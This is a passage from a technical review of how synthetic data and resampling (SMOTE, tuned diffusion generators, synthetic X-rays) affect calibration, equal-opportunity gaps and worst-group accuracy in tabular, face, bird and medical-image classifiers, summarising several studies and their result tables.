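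Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found less harm from SMOTE in random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. On five public data sets, SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies by only 0.009. Discarding common cases was far more harmful, raising the gap from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most unbalanced data set. One recalibration step reduced the calibration error by up to 66 percent and hardly affected the ranking. SMOTE's effect may be smaller because trees can confine its influence to the regions that contain synthetic records. Liu also found that reversing the change in odds works after discarding cases but not after SMOTE, because interpolation alters the features of the rare cases as well as their number.

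Other clinical comparisons are less favorable. In *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), SMOTE and random resampling did not systematically improve ranking across ten data sets with more than 600,000 patients, and they consistently worsened calibration. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for direct comparisons and found 14 that measured calibration. Oversampling worsened it in 9, did no harm in 4 and had mixed effects in 1. They also cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), in which recalibration could not always repair the damage to machine learning models.

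### Where oversampling still helps

The best evidence for oversampling comes from simpler classifiers. In a benchmark of 104 data sets by Kovács (2019), SMOTE raised the average AUROC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881 and that of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. These are improvements in ranking, which a different cutoff could not have produced. But Kovács did not test a strong ensemble of trees or compare SMOTE with giving rare cases more weight.

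In such comparisons by Intharah and colleagues, across all data sets and classifiers, SMOTE beat no resampling 83.5 percent of the time on a cutoff-dependent measure, but only 49.7 percent of the time on AUROC. With random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE gave no reliable gain in AUROC, and adjusting the cutoff beat it on the cutoff-dependent measure. SMOTE lowered the AUROC of TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, by a median of 0.017. A model that already generalizes well from a small table gains little from a cruder method of smoothing the data.

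Many published gains are unreliable because the researchers oversampled the whole data set before dividing it into training and test records. Intharah and colleagues found this error in 46 of the 110 applications they read in full. A synthetic training record may then lie between a real training record and a real test record, so the test is no longer independent. Their review cites more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose nearly perfect scores fell sharply when Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) split the data first. Including oversampled records in the test set is also a mistake, because the score then doesn't measure performance on the patients the model will be used for.

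### Two ways a small group loses out

If most of the real returning patients come from group A, generating more returning patients will mostly add A patients. To help group B, the developer has to decide how many records to add for each of the four combinations of group and label. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) worked out how this choice affects the equal opportunity gap in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*. Their classifier applies one rule to both groups without seeing group membership, and predicts a positive outcome when the estimated risk is at least 50 percent. They identify two kinds of imbalance that can make it miss more positives in B than in A, and neither disappears with unlimited data.

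Prevalence imbalance means that the outcome is less common in B. Suppose 80 percent of patients belong to A, and 30 percent of A's patients return but only 10 percent of B's. B then supplies just 7.7 percent of all returning patients. Now imagine adding genuine returning B patients until B's rate also reaches 30 percent. For patients with a given set of features, the odds of returning are multiplied by

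1 + (OR − 1) × ω

OR is the ratio of A's overall odds to B's, here 3.86, and ω is B's share of the returning patients with those features. The odds nearly quadruple for features found only among B's returning patients and stay the same for features found only among A's. Balancing therefore moves some patients over the cutoff, many of them from B.

The size of the effect depends on who is just below the cutoff. If B supplies 17.7 percent of the returning patients there, the odds rise by a factor of 1.51. Every patient whose log-odds lie within log 1.51, or 0.41, of the cutoff will cross it. If 4.1 percent of all returning patients are in that band, the original imbalance made the model miss an extra 9.4 percent of B's returning patients and an extra 3.6 percent of A's. It thus added 5.8 points to the equal opportunity gap. Ma and colleagues prove the general version:

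gap ≥ κc / (w_A w_B) × log(1 + (OR − 1)(w_B + κ))

w_A (0.923) and w_B (0.077) are the groups' shares of all positives, κ (0.10) is how far B's share of the positives just below the cutoff exceeds w_B, and c (0.10 per unit of log-odds) is the density of positives there. The bound holds only if B is overrepresented among the positives throughout the band below the cutoff, the band contains enough positives, and A's detection rate remains at least as high as B's after balancing.

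Group-size imbalance means that A makes up more than half of the data. If its share is α, the second bound is

gap ≥ κcc′ / (w_A w_B) × (α − ½)

The other conditions are much the same. The new constant c′ measures how quickly the odds just below the cutoff would rise if B's share of the data grew. It is positive only if B patients in that range are more likely to return than A patients with the same recorded features, which could happen if B patients have less access to follow-up care and the records don't include this. If the same features imply the same risk in both groups, c′ is zero and the bound vanishes.

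### Choosing where to add records

The obvious remedy is to add synthetic records until every cell is as large as the largest. Ma and colleagues prove that, if positives make up at most half of each group and other conditions hold, this narrows the gap by at least a certain amount minus a penalty for generator error. They measure each cell's error by total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the generator and its true probability. The penalty grows with the square root of the cells' combined error, weighted by the number of synthetic records each receives.

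In one simulation, groups A and B each had 3,000 negatives, but A had 2,000 positives and B had 1,000. Making all four cells equal requires 1,000 synthetic positives for A and 2,000 for B. An error in B's synthetic positives therefore counts twice as much as an equal error in A's, and B's generator has half as many real cases to learn from. The guarantee does not cover SMOTE, because SMOTE's records all lie on a finite set of lines and so can be at the maximum distance from a continuous distribution under this measure.

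Equalizing the cells may not equalize detection rates, because it changes only the number of cases. If B's returning patients have milder recorded symptoms than A's, a single rule for both groups will still miss more of B's. Equalizing the cells can also reduce accuracy in the real population, where the cells are not equal.

Ma and colleagues therefore propose a search called Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation. It starts with no synthetic records and repeatedly changes the number in one cell. For each candidate, the developer divides the real data into folds, trains the generators and the classifier on all but one fold, and measures the equal opportunity gap and the error rate on the real records in the held-out fold. The search picks the candidate with the smallest gap among those that lose no more than a set amount of accuracy compared with training on the original data.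 If no single change helps enough, it tries other nearby combinations before it stops.

The simulation used 15 features and logistic regression, with 5,000 test records in each cell, so the accuracy figures give all four cells equal weight. These are averages over 200 runs:

| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 points | 61.9% | 0.77 |
| Equal cells, weighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% | 0.79 |
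| Equal cells, SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% | 0.81 |
| Adaptive, weighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% | 0.81 |
| Adaptive, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% | 0.82 |

Most of the improvement came from weighting real records, which the adaptive search used to narrow the gap by 11.3 points. SMOTE narrowed it by another 2.2, possibly because the simulated features included many extreme values and interpolation dampens the influence of outliers. In another simulation, the researchers reduced B's positive cases from 1,500 to 30, and synthetic balancing gave unstable results near the lower end.

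They also tested the method on COMPAS data, a set of US criminal records, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. The groups were men and women, and the generators were SMOTE and a diffusion model. Across 100 random splits, equal cells narrowed the gap in the real test data, and the adaptive search narrowed it further. SMOTE also did better than weighting. When the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each sex, equal cells sometimes predicted less well than the original data, while the adaptive versions predicted better. A smaller gap is a doubtful benefit here, because the "opportunity" being equalized is being correctly flagged as a future offender.

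Testing every candidate on real records is a good safeguard, but only with enough records. With 20 returning B patients and three folds, each fold would contain six or seven, so one more detection would change B's detection rate by about 15 points. The search would then choose among allocations largely by chance. Ma and colleagues' error bound also depends on the smallest cell. Making the cells equal would probably damage calibration whenever the outcome is rare, but their reported results do not include calibration.

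### How well generators copy small groups

A generator can fail a small group by producing too few of its members. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined several generative adversarial networks trained on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients in Boston. About 71 percent of the patients were White, 8 percent Black and 2 percent Asian. The researchers compared the share of each combination of age, sex and race in the real and synthetic records, and found that many combinations were too common or too rare in the synthetic ones. Adding a small number of records to the underrepresented combinations before training the generator improved the balance. However, this measure only counts people, so the synthetic data could include the right number of older Asian women but list the wrong illnesses for them.

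Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, compared the contents of synthetic and real records. They used nearly 490,000 US census records from five states, with about ten times as many White people as Black people. Their generators were statistical models that learn which columns depend on which others. For every pair of columns, they tabulated the real and synthetic data and calculated the percentage of records that would have to change for the two tables to match. They also trained classifiers to predict income level, some on real data and some on synthetic data, and compared their performance on real people's records.

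The table gives the results for men with two of the generators, AIM and MST. AIM can represent fairly complex relationships, while MST links the dataset's columns in a simple tree. The last two columns of the table show how many hundredths of AUROC the classifier lost when trained on synthetic data.

| Generator | Mismatch, White men | Mismatch, Black men | AUROC loss, White men | AUROC loss, Black men |
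|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, shared | 3.17 | 12.03 | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| AIM, one per group | 1.55 | 2.98 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| MST, shared | 7.55 | 16.04 | 7.94 | 8.02 |
| MST, one per group | 4.81 | 6.91 | 7.29 | 16.17 |

With a shared generator, the mismatch was two to four times as large for Black men as for White men, and results for women were similar. Scarcity cannot be the main reason, because the training data included tens of thousands of Black people, and using a separate AIM generator for each group reduced the mismatch for Black men by three quarters without adding any records. Andrey and colleagues suggest that a shared generator selects relationships that suit the majority, much as the agency's imputation model assigned everyone the same benefit from a job course. In artificial data with known relationships, groups fared worse when they were small or had more complex relationships,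 and worst when both were true.

Privacy protection can undo the benefit of separate generators. Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person was in the data, and the same amount of noise distorts a small count more than a large one. With AIM or MST at the strictest privacy setting, separate generators barely reduced the mismatch for Black people.

Closer resemblance did not guarantee better predictions either. With AIM, separate generators greatly reduced the mismatch for Black men but left the classifier's loss about the same. With MST, they cut the mismatch by more than half but doubled the loss, so choosing the MST files only by their resemblance to the census would have led to worse predictions for Black men. Andrey and colleagues suspect that the separate models missed some relationships useful for predicting income that the shared model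 had captured.

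## Adding synthetic photographs to unbalanced image sets

A synthetic photograph can show the right kind of person with the right expression and still differ from real photographs in small ways that a classifier can detect. If a developer balances a data set with such pictures, the classifier can learn to use these differences as a new shortcut.

### How balancing creates a shortcut

Suppose a developer has 2,000 real photographs for training a smile classifier, and most of the men in them smile while most of the women do not. The developer generates 800 images of smiling women and 800 of unsmiling men, which brings each combination of gender and expression to 900 pictures.

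| Cell | Real | Synthetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling men | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Unsmiling men | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Smiling women | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Unsmiling women | 900 | 0 | 900 |

Smiling is now independent of sex, so a classifier that used sex alone would be right only half the time. But every synthetic woman smiles, while only 10 percent of the real women do, and no synthetic man smiles, while 90 percent of the real men do. A classifier that can detect the generator's traces can therefore predict a smile for real men and synthetic women, and no smile for everyone else. This rule is right for 3,400 of the 3,600 training pictures, or 94 percent, without using the mouth. In use, where every photograph is real, a classifier that relies on it will label all men as smiling and all women as unsmiling, so its worst-group accuracy will be zero.

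Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that no amount of added synthetic data can remove this kind of link. Let Y be the label, B the group and G the source of a picture, real or synthetic. If Y depends on B in the original data, then in every augmented version of the data

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

Group and source together still help to predict the label, because adding synthetic pictures does not change the real ones. In the example, 90 percent of real men and 10 percent of real women smile. If sex and source together did not help to predict smiling, both figures would equal the overall share of smiles, which is impossible because they differ.

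Some developers instead add a balanced synthetic set, such as 400 pictures for each cell. Half of the synthetic women smile, but only 10 percent of the real women do. The combined set is still unbalanced, with 28 percent of women and 72 percent of men smiling.

The theorem is about counts, so it would hold even if the synthetic pictures were perfect. The link would then be harmless, because no classifier could tell synthetic pictures from real ones. When they do differ, the theorem does not give the size of the effect. A developer could break the link by discarding or reweighting real photographs, but the result would then depend heavily on the 200 real pictures in the rare cells, which were so few that the developer had to generate more.

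A detectable trace also undermines the guarantee that Ma and colleagues proved for equal cells. If every synthetic picture has the trace and no real one does, the total variation distance in their error penalty reaches its maximum of 1, however lifelike the pictures look. Their result is then unlikely to guarantee any improvement.

### Do classifiers use the traces?

Software can detect generated images. *HiMix* (2026) reports that even a weaker variant of a detector caught 86 percent of those in a standard benchmark, at a setting that should wrongly flag 1 percent of real images. Detectors do much worse on generators whose design differs greatly from those they trained on, according to research reviewed in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025). That weakness would do little to stop a smile classifier from learning to recognize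 generated images, because its training set contains hundreds of examples from the same generator.

The most direct evidence that classifiers exploit the difference between synthetic and real images comes from a problem unrelated to fairness. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) studies classifiers that must learn new categories after the developer has lost access to photographs of the old ones. The researchers replaced the missing photographs with synthetic pictures, so the classifiers trained on synthetic pictures of the old categories and real photographs of the new ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, the classifiers learned ten categories at a time and averaged only 33 percent accuracy. They assigned most real photographs of old categories to the newest ones.

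Yet the same classifiers distinguished well between categories learned at the same time, so the synthetic pictures contained the necessary information. A newer generator hardly helped. Accuracy was 32.7 percent with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model from 2022, and 33.3 percent with Qwen-Image, from 2025. Accuracy rose to 70 percent once the researchers suppressed the features that separated real from synthetic pictures and pulled the two sources closer together. This is an extreme case, because the source of a training picture always revealed whether its category was old or new. In the smile example the link is weaker, but still strong enough for a classifier to use.

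Qraitem and colleagues found signs of the same behavior in classifiers trained on mixed data. The classifiers' internal features formed separate clusters for real and synthetic pictures. Maps of the image regions that influenced a prediction showed that the classifiers relied on generation errors, such as a dog's paw with three toes instead of four.

### Synthetic pictures first, real ones second

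The remedy in *From Fake to Real* is to train on synthetic and real pictures in separate stages. The developer first trains a classifier on a balanced set of synthetic pictures, then continues training it on the real photographs. All the pictures in each stage have the same source, so traces of the generator cannot help the classifier predict the label. Researchers have also tried synthetic pretraining on chest X-rays.

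Qraitem and colleagues tested this on three data sets. In CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of the celebrity collection, the task was to recognize smiles, and smiling was linked to sex. In UTKFace, a set of faces of all ages, the task was to recognize sex, which was linked to age. In SpuCo Animals, the task was to recognize types of dogs and birds, each linked to a background. The researchers removed photographs from the rare cells to make the majority group 90, 95, 97, 99 or 99.9 percent of each class (SpuCo Animals started at 95). They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an external source, as the generator.

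Training in two stages matched or beat mixing in every setting, and improved worst-group accuracy by up to 20 points over earlier methods. These are the averages for SpuCo Animals on real test photographs:

| Training data and order | Worst-group accuracy | Average over cells |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Mixed, all cells equal | 59.5% | 75.6% |
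| Mixed, balanced synthetic set added | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Real, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

The order matters because the last stage makes the final adjustments to the classifier. If that stage uses real photographs, the classifier adapts to the kind of picture it will be used on. Training on synthetic ones last probably fits it to the generator's peculiarities instead, which is how Qraitem and colleagues explain the 13-point difference. The reported margins on several of these figures are 5 to 8 points, so the smaller differences in the table may mean little.

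On CelebA-HQ, worst-group accuracy averaged 58.9 percent without synthetic pictures and 82.3 percent after pretraining on a balanced synthetic set. It still reached 69.6 percent when the synthetic set had the same bias as the real one, so nearly half of the improvement came from pretraining on additional pictures of faces, whatever their balance. Qraitem and colleagues did not compare the synthetic pictures with real ones retrieved from the generator's training collection. In earlier work that Kua and Song cite, such real pictures did as well as synthetic ones or better.

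In the second stage, the classifier can relearn the shortcut from the real photographs, which are still biased. Combining the method with either GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest training error, or oversampling of the rare cells raised worst-group accuracy by about another 3 points. These corrections helped more when the balanced synthetic set was mixed with the real data, raising the average across all data sets from 52.6 to 69.0 percent. That was still slightly below the 70.3 percent that two-stage training achieved without correction. Mixing also doubles the number of groups to correct for, since real women and synthetic women, for example, count separately.

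### Generators tuned to each group

Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept the two stages in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* but changed the pictures and the final training. Stable Diffusion often ignores unusual requests. When they asked it for a waterbird on land, more than half of the pictures they examined contained water, even with an explicit instruction to leave it out. This matters for Waterbirds, a benchmark whose creators pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, usually matching the background to the bird.

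Basu and colleagues therefore tuned the generator on real pictures from each cell, in three ways. LoRA trains a small set of extra parameters. DreamBooth trains the generator to associate a new word with the pictures in a cell. DreamBooth was designed for a single subject, such as one particular dog, but a cell like "blond men" contains many different people. So for the third method, which they call Clustered DreamBooth, they divided each cell into clusters of similar pictures and tuned a separate generator on each cluster.

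Each method produced 5,000 pictures per cell, and the researchers kept the 75 percent that best matched the description of the class and, where possible, the real pictures in the cell. They trained a classifier on the pictures they kept, then retrained only its last layer on the real photographs. This prevented the biased real photographs from changing the earlier layers, which turn a picture into features.

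In the table, the first figure in each column is the worst-group accuracy on the original data. The second is for a version of the data in which 99.9 percent of the training pictures follow the bias.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (blond hair) | UTKFace (sex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No synthetic data* | | | |
| Ordinary training | 63.7 / 29.0 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 74.3 / 31.0 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 / 23.5 | 88.9 / 27.2 | 81.6 / 30.5 |
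| *With synthetic data* | | | |
| Method of Qraitem and colleagues | 69.5 / 57.3 | 68.9 / 22.8 | 67.4 / 55.0 |
| Untuned generator | 74.6 / 69.9 | 76.4 / 77.1 | 62.0 / 67.8 |
| LoRA | 86.5 / 61.5 | 82.3 / 73.5 | 68.6 / 64.5 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 / 82.4 | 82.1 / 78.8 | 57.9 / 66.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 / 84.2 | 84.1 / 81.8 | 76.0 / 60.5 |

On the original data, GroupDRO outperformed every synthetic method on all three benchmarks. The smallest groups contained 56 pictures in Waterbirds, 103 in UTKFace and 1,387 in CelebA, which was apparently enough for reweighting to work. A developer with that many real examples and reliable group labels would have little reason to generate pictures.

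UTKFace is the least favorable case for synthetic data. Four of the five synthetic methods did worse than ordinary training. Only Clustered DreamBooth did better, by 1.7 points averaged over three runs, but its average accuracy across the cells was a point lower. Adding hundreds or thousands of pictures to a cell does little good if they look alike, and the plain DreamBooth pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and ethnic backgrounds. The clustered ones were more varied.

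At 99.9 percent bias the ranking reverses. A training set the size of Waterbirds then has about five pictures that go against the bias, and GroupDRO did slightly worse than ordinary training on every benchmark. Clustered DreamBooth lost only 2 to 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA. There were too few pictures of blond men to tune a generator on, so the researchers used generators tuned on blond women and relied on Stable Diffusion's earlier, general training to change the sex. The same method failed for girls in UTKFace. Some of the pictures showed boys, some were in black and white, and others did not resemble the data set. The untuned generator gave the best result. The researchers could detect the failure because they still had real test photographs of girls, which a developer with so few examples might lack.

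The second stage of Qraitem and colleagues' method can be fragile. On the most biased version of CelebA, the method reached only 22.8 percent, less than ordinary training. Basu and colleagues used one learning rate (the size of each training step) throughout, while Qraitem and colleagues had chosen a rate for each data set and bias level. Basu and colleagues argue that retraining the whole network brings back the bias unless a developer tunes the retraining extensively. In their own method, the real photographs made little difference except on UTKFace. Clustered DreamBooth reached 87.4 percent on Waterbirds and 83.9 percent on CelebA after the synthetic stage alone, and the final stage added less than a point.

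### Is mixing always a mistake?

The extended version of *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) also tests mixing the Clustered DreamBooth pictures with real ones. On CelebA, a classifier trained on the mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 48.3 percent, almost the same as ordinary training and far below the 84.1 percent from two-stage training. The 15,000 synthetic pictures may have had little weight among more than 160,000 real ones, but a mixture with equal numbers in each cell did no better, at 46.7 percent. Some of the difference may also come from the last-layer stage of two-stage training, which samples blond and non-blond people equally often. On Waterbirds, mixing gave 78 to 79 percent, well above ordinary training but 9 to 10 points below two-stage training.

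*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) describes a more useful way to mix synthetic and real pictures, which does not need group labels. The method clusters the pictures in each class by visual similarity, tunes Stable Diffusion to reproduce each cluster, and generates more pictures for the rare clusters. Adding these to the real data raised worst-group accuracy by 4 points on Waterbirds, 5 on CelebA and 6 on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs in different surroundings. Adding the same number of pictures from an untuned generator lowered worst-group accuracy by 3 points on Waterbirds and changed it by less than 2 on the other two sets.

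Most of the final improvement came after mixing, when Luo and colleagues retrained the last layer on a small, balanced set of synthetic pictures. This raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5 to 89.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 49.8 to 85.7 percent on CelebA. Because every picture in this set was synthetic, the classifier could not use the difference between real and synthetic pictures as a shortcut. When the researchers instead retrained the last layer on balanced real photographs, the classifier that had trained on mixed data beat one that had trained only on real data by 18.5 points on CelebA. Mixing had therefore produced better features on CelebA, but the original last layer made little use of them.

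Methods that use real group labels and no synthetic data still did better on these two benchmarks. Luo and colleagues cite published results in which retraining the last layer on balanced real photographs gave 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and 88.3 percent on CelebA. The case for *SAGE* is strongest when a developer does not know which pictures belong to the rare group.

Training can also start with real photographs if the second stage changes only part of the network. In *AIM-Fair*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with a classifier trained on biased real photographs and adjust selected parameters using balanced synthetic ones. To choose the parameters, they calculate how training on each of three sets would change each parameter: biased real photographs, equally biased synthetic photographs and balanced synthetic photographs. They select parameters that respond strongly to the change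 in balance but weakly to the change from real to synthetic. For smile recognition on CelebA, this gave better overall accuracy and fairness than adjusting every parameter, while adding synthetic photographs to the real data did little for fairness.

### Using a picture's origin during training

A developer who generates pictures knows which ones are synthetic, and two methods from 2026 use this knowledge in training. The first is the one that raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 33 to 70 percent. The researchers had both real photographs and synthetic pictures for the newest categories. They compared the two within a category to find the directions in the classifier's features along which they differed. They then shrank the features along those directions for all categories, including the ones with no real photographs left.

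Shrinking these directions by 80 percent worked best. Removing them completely reduced accuracy to 57 percent, apparently because they also carried information about the objects. For the smile classifier, a developer could also generate photographs of smiling men and unsmiling women, then compare them with the 900 real photographs in each of those categories. The experiments did not cover unbalanced groups of people, so it is uncertain how well this would work.

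Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, record the origin of each part of a picture. They start with a real photograph, have a generator change the background, and compare the two versions pixel by pixel. Regions that changed a lot count as edited, and the rest should contain the original bird or animal. During training, they penalize the classifier in proportion to how strongly small changes in the edited region would affect its score for the correct label:

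total loss = classification error + α × (sensitivity to edited pixels)²

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 62.2 percent with ordinary training, 71.4 percent with edited pictures added, and 80.7 percent with both the edited pictures and the penalty. The penalty added less than a point on two other collections of animal photographs, where backgrounds were probably less of a problem. In a related experiment on locating birds, replacing the true record of origin with a random mask lowered the result by nearly 5 points, so the benefit did not come from the penalty alone. These are all overall figures and do not show what happened to the rarest combinations of bird and background.

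This approach requires a real subject in an edited scene. Entirely synthetic faces, such as those used to train face verification systems, have no original region to protect. The penalty could also miss faint traces that an editing model leaves across the whole picture, because the mask covers only the pixels that changed most.

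## Synthetic medical images for underrepresented patients

The most encouraging results for synthetic images come from medicine, where researchers have tested classifiers on real patients from hospitals that supplied no labelled training images. The best known of these studies, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024), covers chest X-rays, photographs of skin and microscope images of lymph nodes. A longer preprint of the same title (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023) explains how the team chose and mixed the images.

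### Learning from pictures without a diagnosis

Ktena and colleagues first train a diffusion model on images labelled with a diagnosis and, where available, on unlabelled images. They give the model the diagnosis for each labelled image, and sometimes an attribute of the patient, such as sex, but leave this input blank for unlabelled images. They then use the model to generate images with a given diagnosis and attribute, and train a classifier on these together with the real labelled images.

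The synthetic pictures keep the original mix of diagnoses but show each value of the attribute equally often. The probability of a synthetic example is

p(y) × u(a) × p̂(x | y, a)

In this formula, y is the diagnosis, a is the attribute and x is the image. p is the frequency of each diagnosis in the real data, u gives every value of the attribute the same probability, and p̂ is the generator. If 2 percent of the real cases are melanomas and 1 percent of the patients are men, then 2 percent of the synthetic cases are melanomas and half show men. Keeping overall disease rates the same avoids the inflated risks that come from balancing outcomes. But the formula gives men and women the same rate of melanoma, so predicted risks could still be wrong for a group whose real rate differs. The study's main measures do not include calibration.

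The researchers tuned the ratio of real to synthetic images separately for each task. For the skin task, they left out synthetic images of the four most common conditions, because doing so usually raised accuracy and narrowed the gap between the sexes in trial runs. Most of the benefit therefore came from synthetic images of rarer conditions.

The three tasks differed in what the generator could learn from beyond the labelled images:

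| Task | Extra images for the generator | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes | 1.8 million unlabelled, from the training hospitals | A new hospital |
| Chest X-rays | Images with uncertain diagnoses, from the training hospital | A new hospital |
| Skin | Unlabelled photographs, including some from Australia and Colombia | Australia and Colombia |

### Results inside and outside the training hospitals

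In the lymph node task, the classifier had to detect breast cancer that had spread. Hospitals stain their slides differently, which can cause errors in a classifier trained elsewhere. To imitate underrepresentation, Ktena and colleagues kept only 1,000 or 100 labelled images from two of the three training hospitals. Synthetic images raised accuracy and narrowed the gap between hospitals, especially when only 100 labelled images were kept. However, the generator still had about 600,000 unlabelled images from each of the two hospitals, whereas a small ethnic group often has few images, labelled or unlabelled.

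At the new hospital, the best classifier was trained with both synthetic images and random color changes. Its accuracy was 48.5 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of a classifier trained without augmentation, but only 3.2 percent higher than that of one trained with color changes alone. Changing the colors of real images therefore achieved most of the gain without a generator.

The X-ray classifier trained on 201,055 images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. On images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), synthetic data raised the average AUROC for five conditions by 5.2 percent and reduced the gap between men and women by 44.6 percent. The NIH images have no race labels, so the gap between racial groups was measured on Stanford's test images, where it fell by 31.7 percent. AUROC for an enlarged heart rose by 21.1 percent when the classifier trained only on synthetic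 images, but the gain on NIH images for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, was marginal. In these comparisons the researchers specified only the diagnosis when generating images, so the smaller sex gap did not come from requesting more images of women.

The largest gains were in skin disease. The labelled photographs came from patients in Hawaii and California, and the researchers reduced the number of men to 115, compared with 8,972 women. They then measured sensitivity, the share of dangerous skin cancers that the classifier detected. Synthetic pictures conditioned on diagnosis and sex raised sensitivity by 27.3 percent on US test photographs and by 63.5 percent on Australian ones. On the Australian photographs, the gap between the sexes shrank to less than a seventh of its former size, while repeating the photographs of men narrowed it only slightly. When the training data included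 1,157 men, however, adding synthetic images slightly reduced performance, according to the preprint.

### What the outside pictures contributed

Kulynych and colleagues attribute the success of this study to outside information, including unlabelled images from the places where the classifier would be used. This plausibly explains the skin results. The US training data contained fewer than 50 melanomas, while the Australian collection consisted mainly of high-risk conditions. Slightly over half of the Australian patients were men. The generator could therefore learn from the Australian photographs how cancers look in Australian patients and in men, even without labels showing which photographs were of cancers.

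Ktena and colleagues illustrate the principle with artificial data in which each class forms a cluster of points. The unlabelled points show where the clusters are, and a few labelled points are enough to identify the class of each cluster. Unlabelled points help much less when the clusters overlap heavily, as they might for melanomas and harmless moles that look alike.

The preprint does not compare skin generators trained with and without the outside photographs, so how much those photographs contributed is unclear. It also gives 6,639 as the size of both the Australian collection and the Australian test set, so the generator may have trained on the test photographs, though without their diagnoses. A hospital could similarly train a generator on pictures of past patients, but it would not have pictures of future ones.

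Images from outside sources cannot explain the X-ray results. The generator had no NIH images, only some extra Stanford ones whose diagnoses were too uncertain for training the classifier. Yet its synthetic images helped the classifier more on X-rays from the NIH than on those from Stanford. The most likely explanation is smoothing, which discourages a classifier from fitting chance patterns. Ktena and colleagues compare diffusion models to other methods that have this effect.

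They also looked for why synthetic images helped the skin classifiers. With synthetic images, the classifiers' internal features differed less between the US and Australian photographs than with ordinary image changes. But RandAugment, a standard recipe of random distortions, reduced the difference even more without improving cancer detection in Australia, so more similar features are not enough to explain the gain.

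### Chest X-rays made to order

A later study, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a developer could specify the patient in more detail. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 67,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, each paired with a summary of the radiologist's report and the patient's age, race and sex. They then prompted the model for several versions of each case, covering both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, with ages within five years of the original patient's.

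Other software estimated the age, sex and race of the patient in each synthetic image. If the estimates did not match the request, the generator tried up to three more times. The researchers discarded the 58,558 requests that still failed, or 9.4 percent of 623,712. Their counts imply that about 58,000 of these were for Asian patients, or 37 percent of all requests for Asian patients. For White patients the failure rate was about 0.1 percent. The real training set contained only 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients, so the generator failed most often for the group that most needed new images. The Asian images that passed may also be less varied than real ones, since the software had to classify each one as Asian. This filter did not check whether the image showed the right disease.

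The researchers trained classifiers on real images alone, on synthetic images alone, on a mixture of the two, and on synthetic images followed by real ones. The two-stage order keeps the classifiers from using traces of the generator as a shortcut. The table gives the average AUROC on real test images. MIMIC is the Boston collection, PadChest comes from Spain, and VinDr comes from Vietnam.

| Test data | Real only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
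|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Two-stage training beat training on real data alone in all five collections. Mixing real and synthetic images gave no gain on the Boston or Vietnam collections, but did about as well as two-stage training on CheXpert.

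A classifier pretrained on synthetic X-rays needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all the real X-rays. A hospital with only 10,000 X-rays should not expect the same result, because the generator was trained on the full Boston training set.

It is also unclear how much the demographic balance mattered. None of the four strategies used an unbalanced synthetic set, and the classifiers trained only on real images had been pretrained on ordinary photographs instead of X-rays. Pretraining on more X-rays might have helped regardless of their demographic balance, just as more pictures of faces helped in the smile experiments by Qraitem and colleagues.

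### Better for everyone, or more equal?

A classifier can improve for every group without becoming more equal. If AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.83 in one group and from 0.65 to 0.68 in another, both groups benefit but the gap remains 0.15. Moroianu and colleagues measured the gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served groups, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Groups and test data | Real only | Synthetic, then real |
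|---|---|---|
| *Sex and race* | | |
| MIMIC | 0.149 (0.110–0.188) | 0.149 (0.105–0.193) |
| CheXpert | 0.051 (0.027–0.075) | 0.038 (0.021–0.055) |
| *Sex and age* | | |
| MIMIC | 0.110 (0.084–0.137) | 0.104 (0.084–0.123) |
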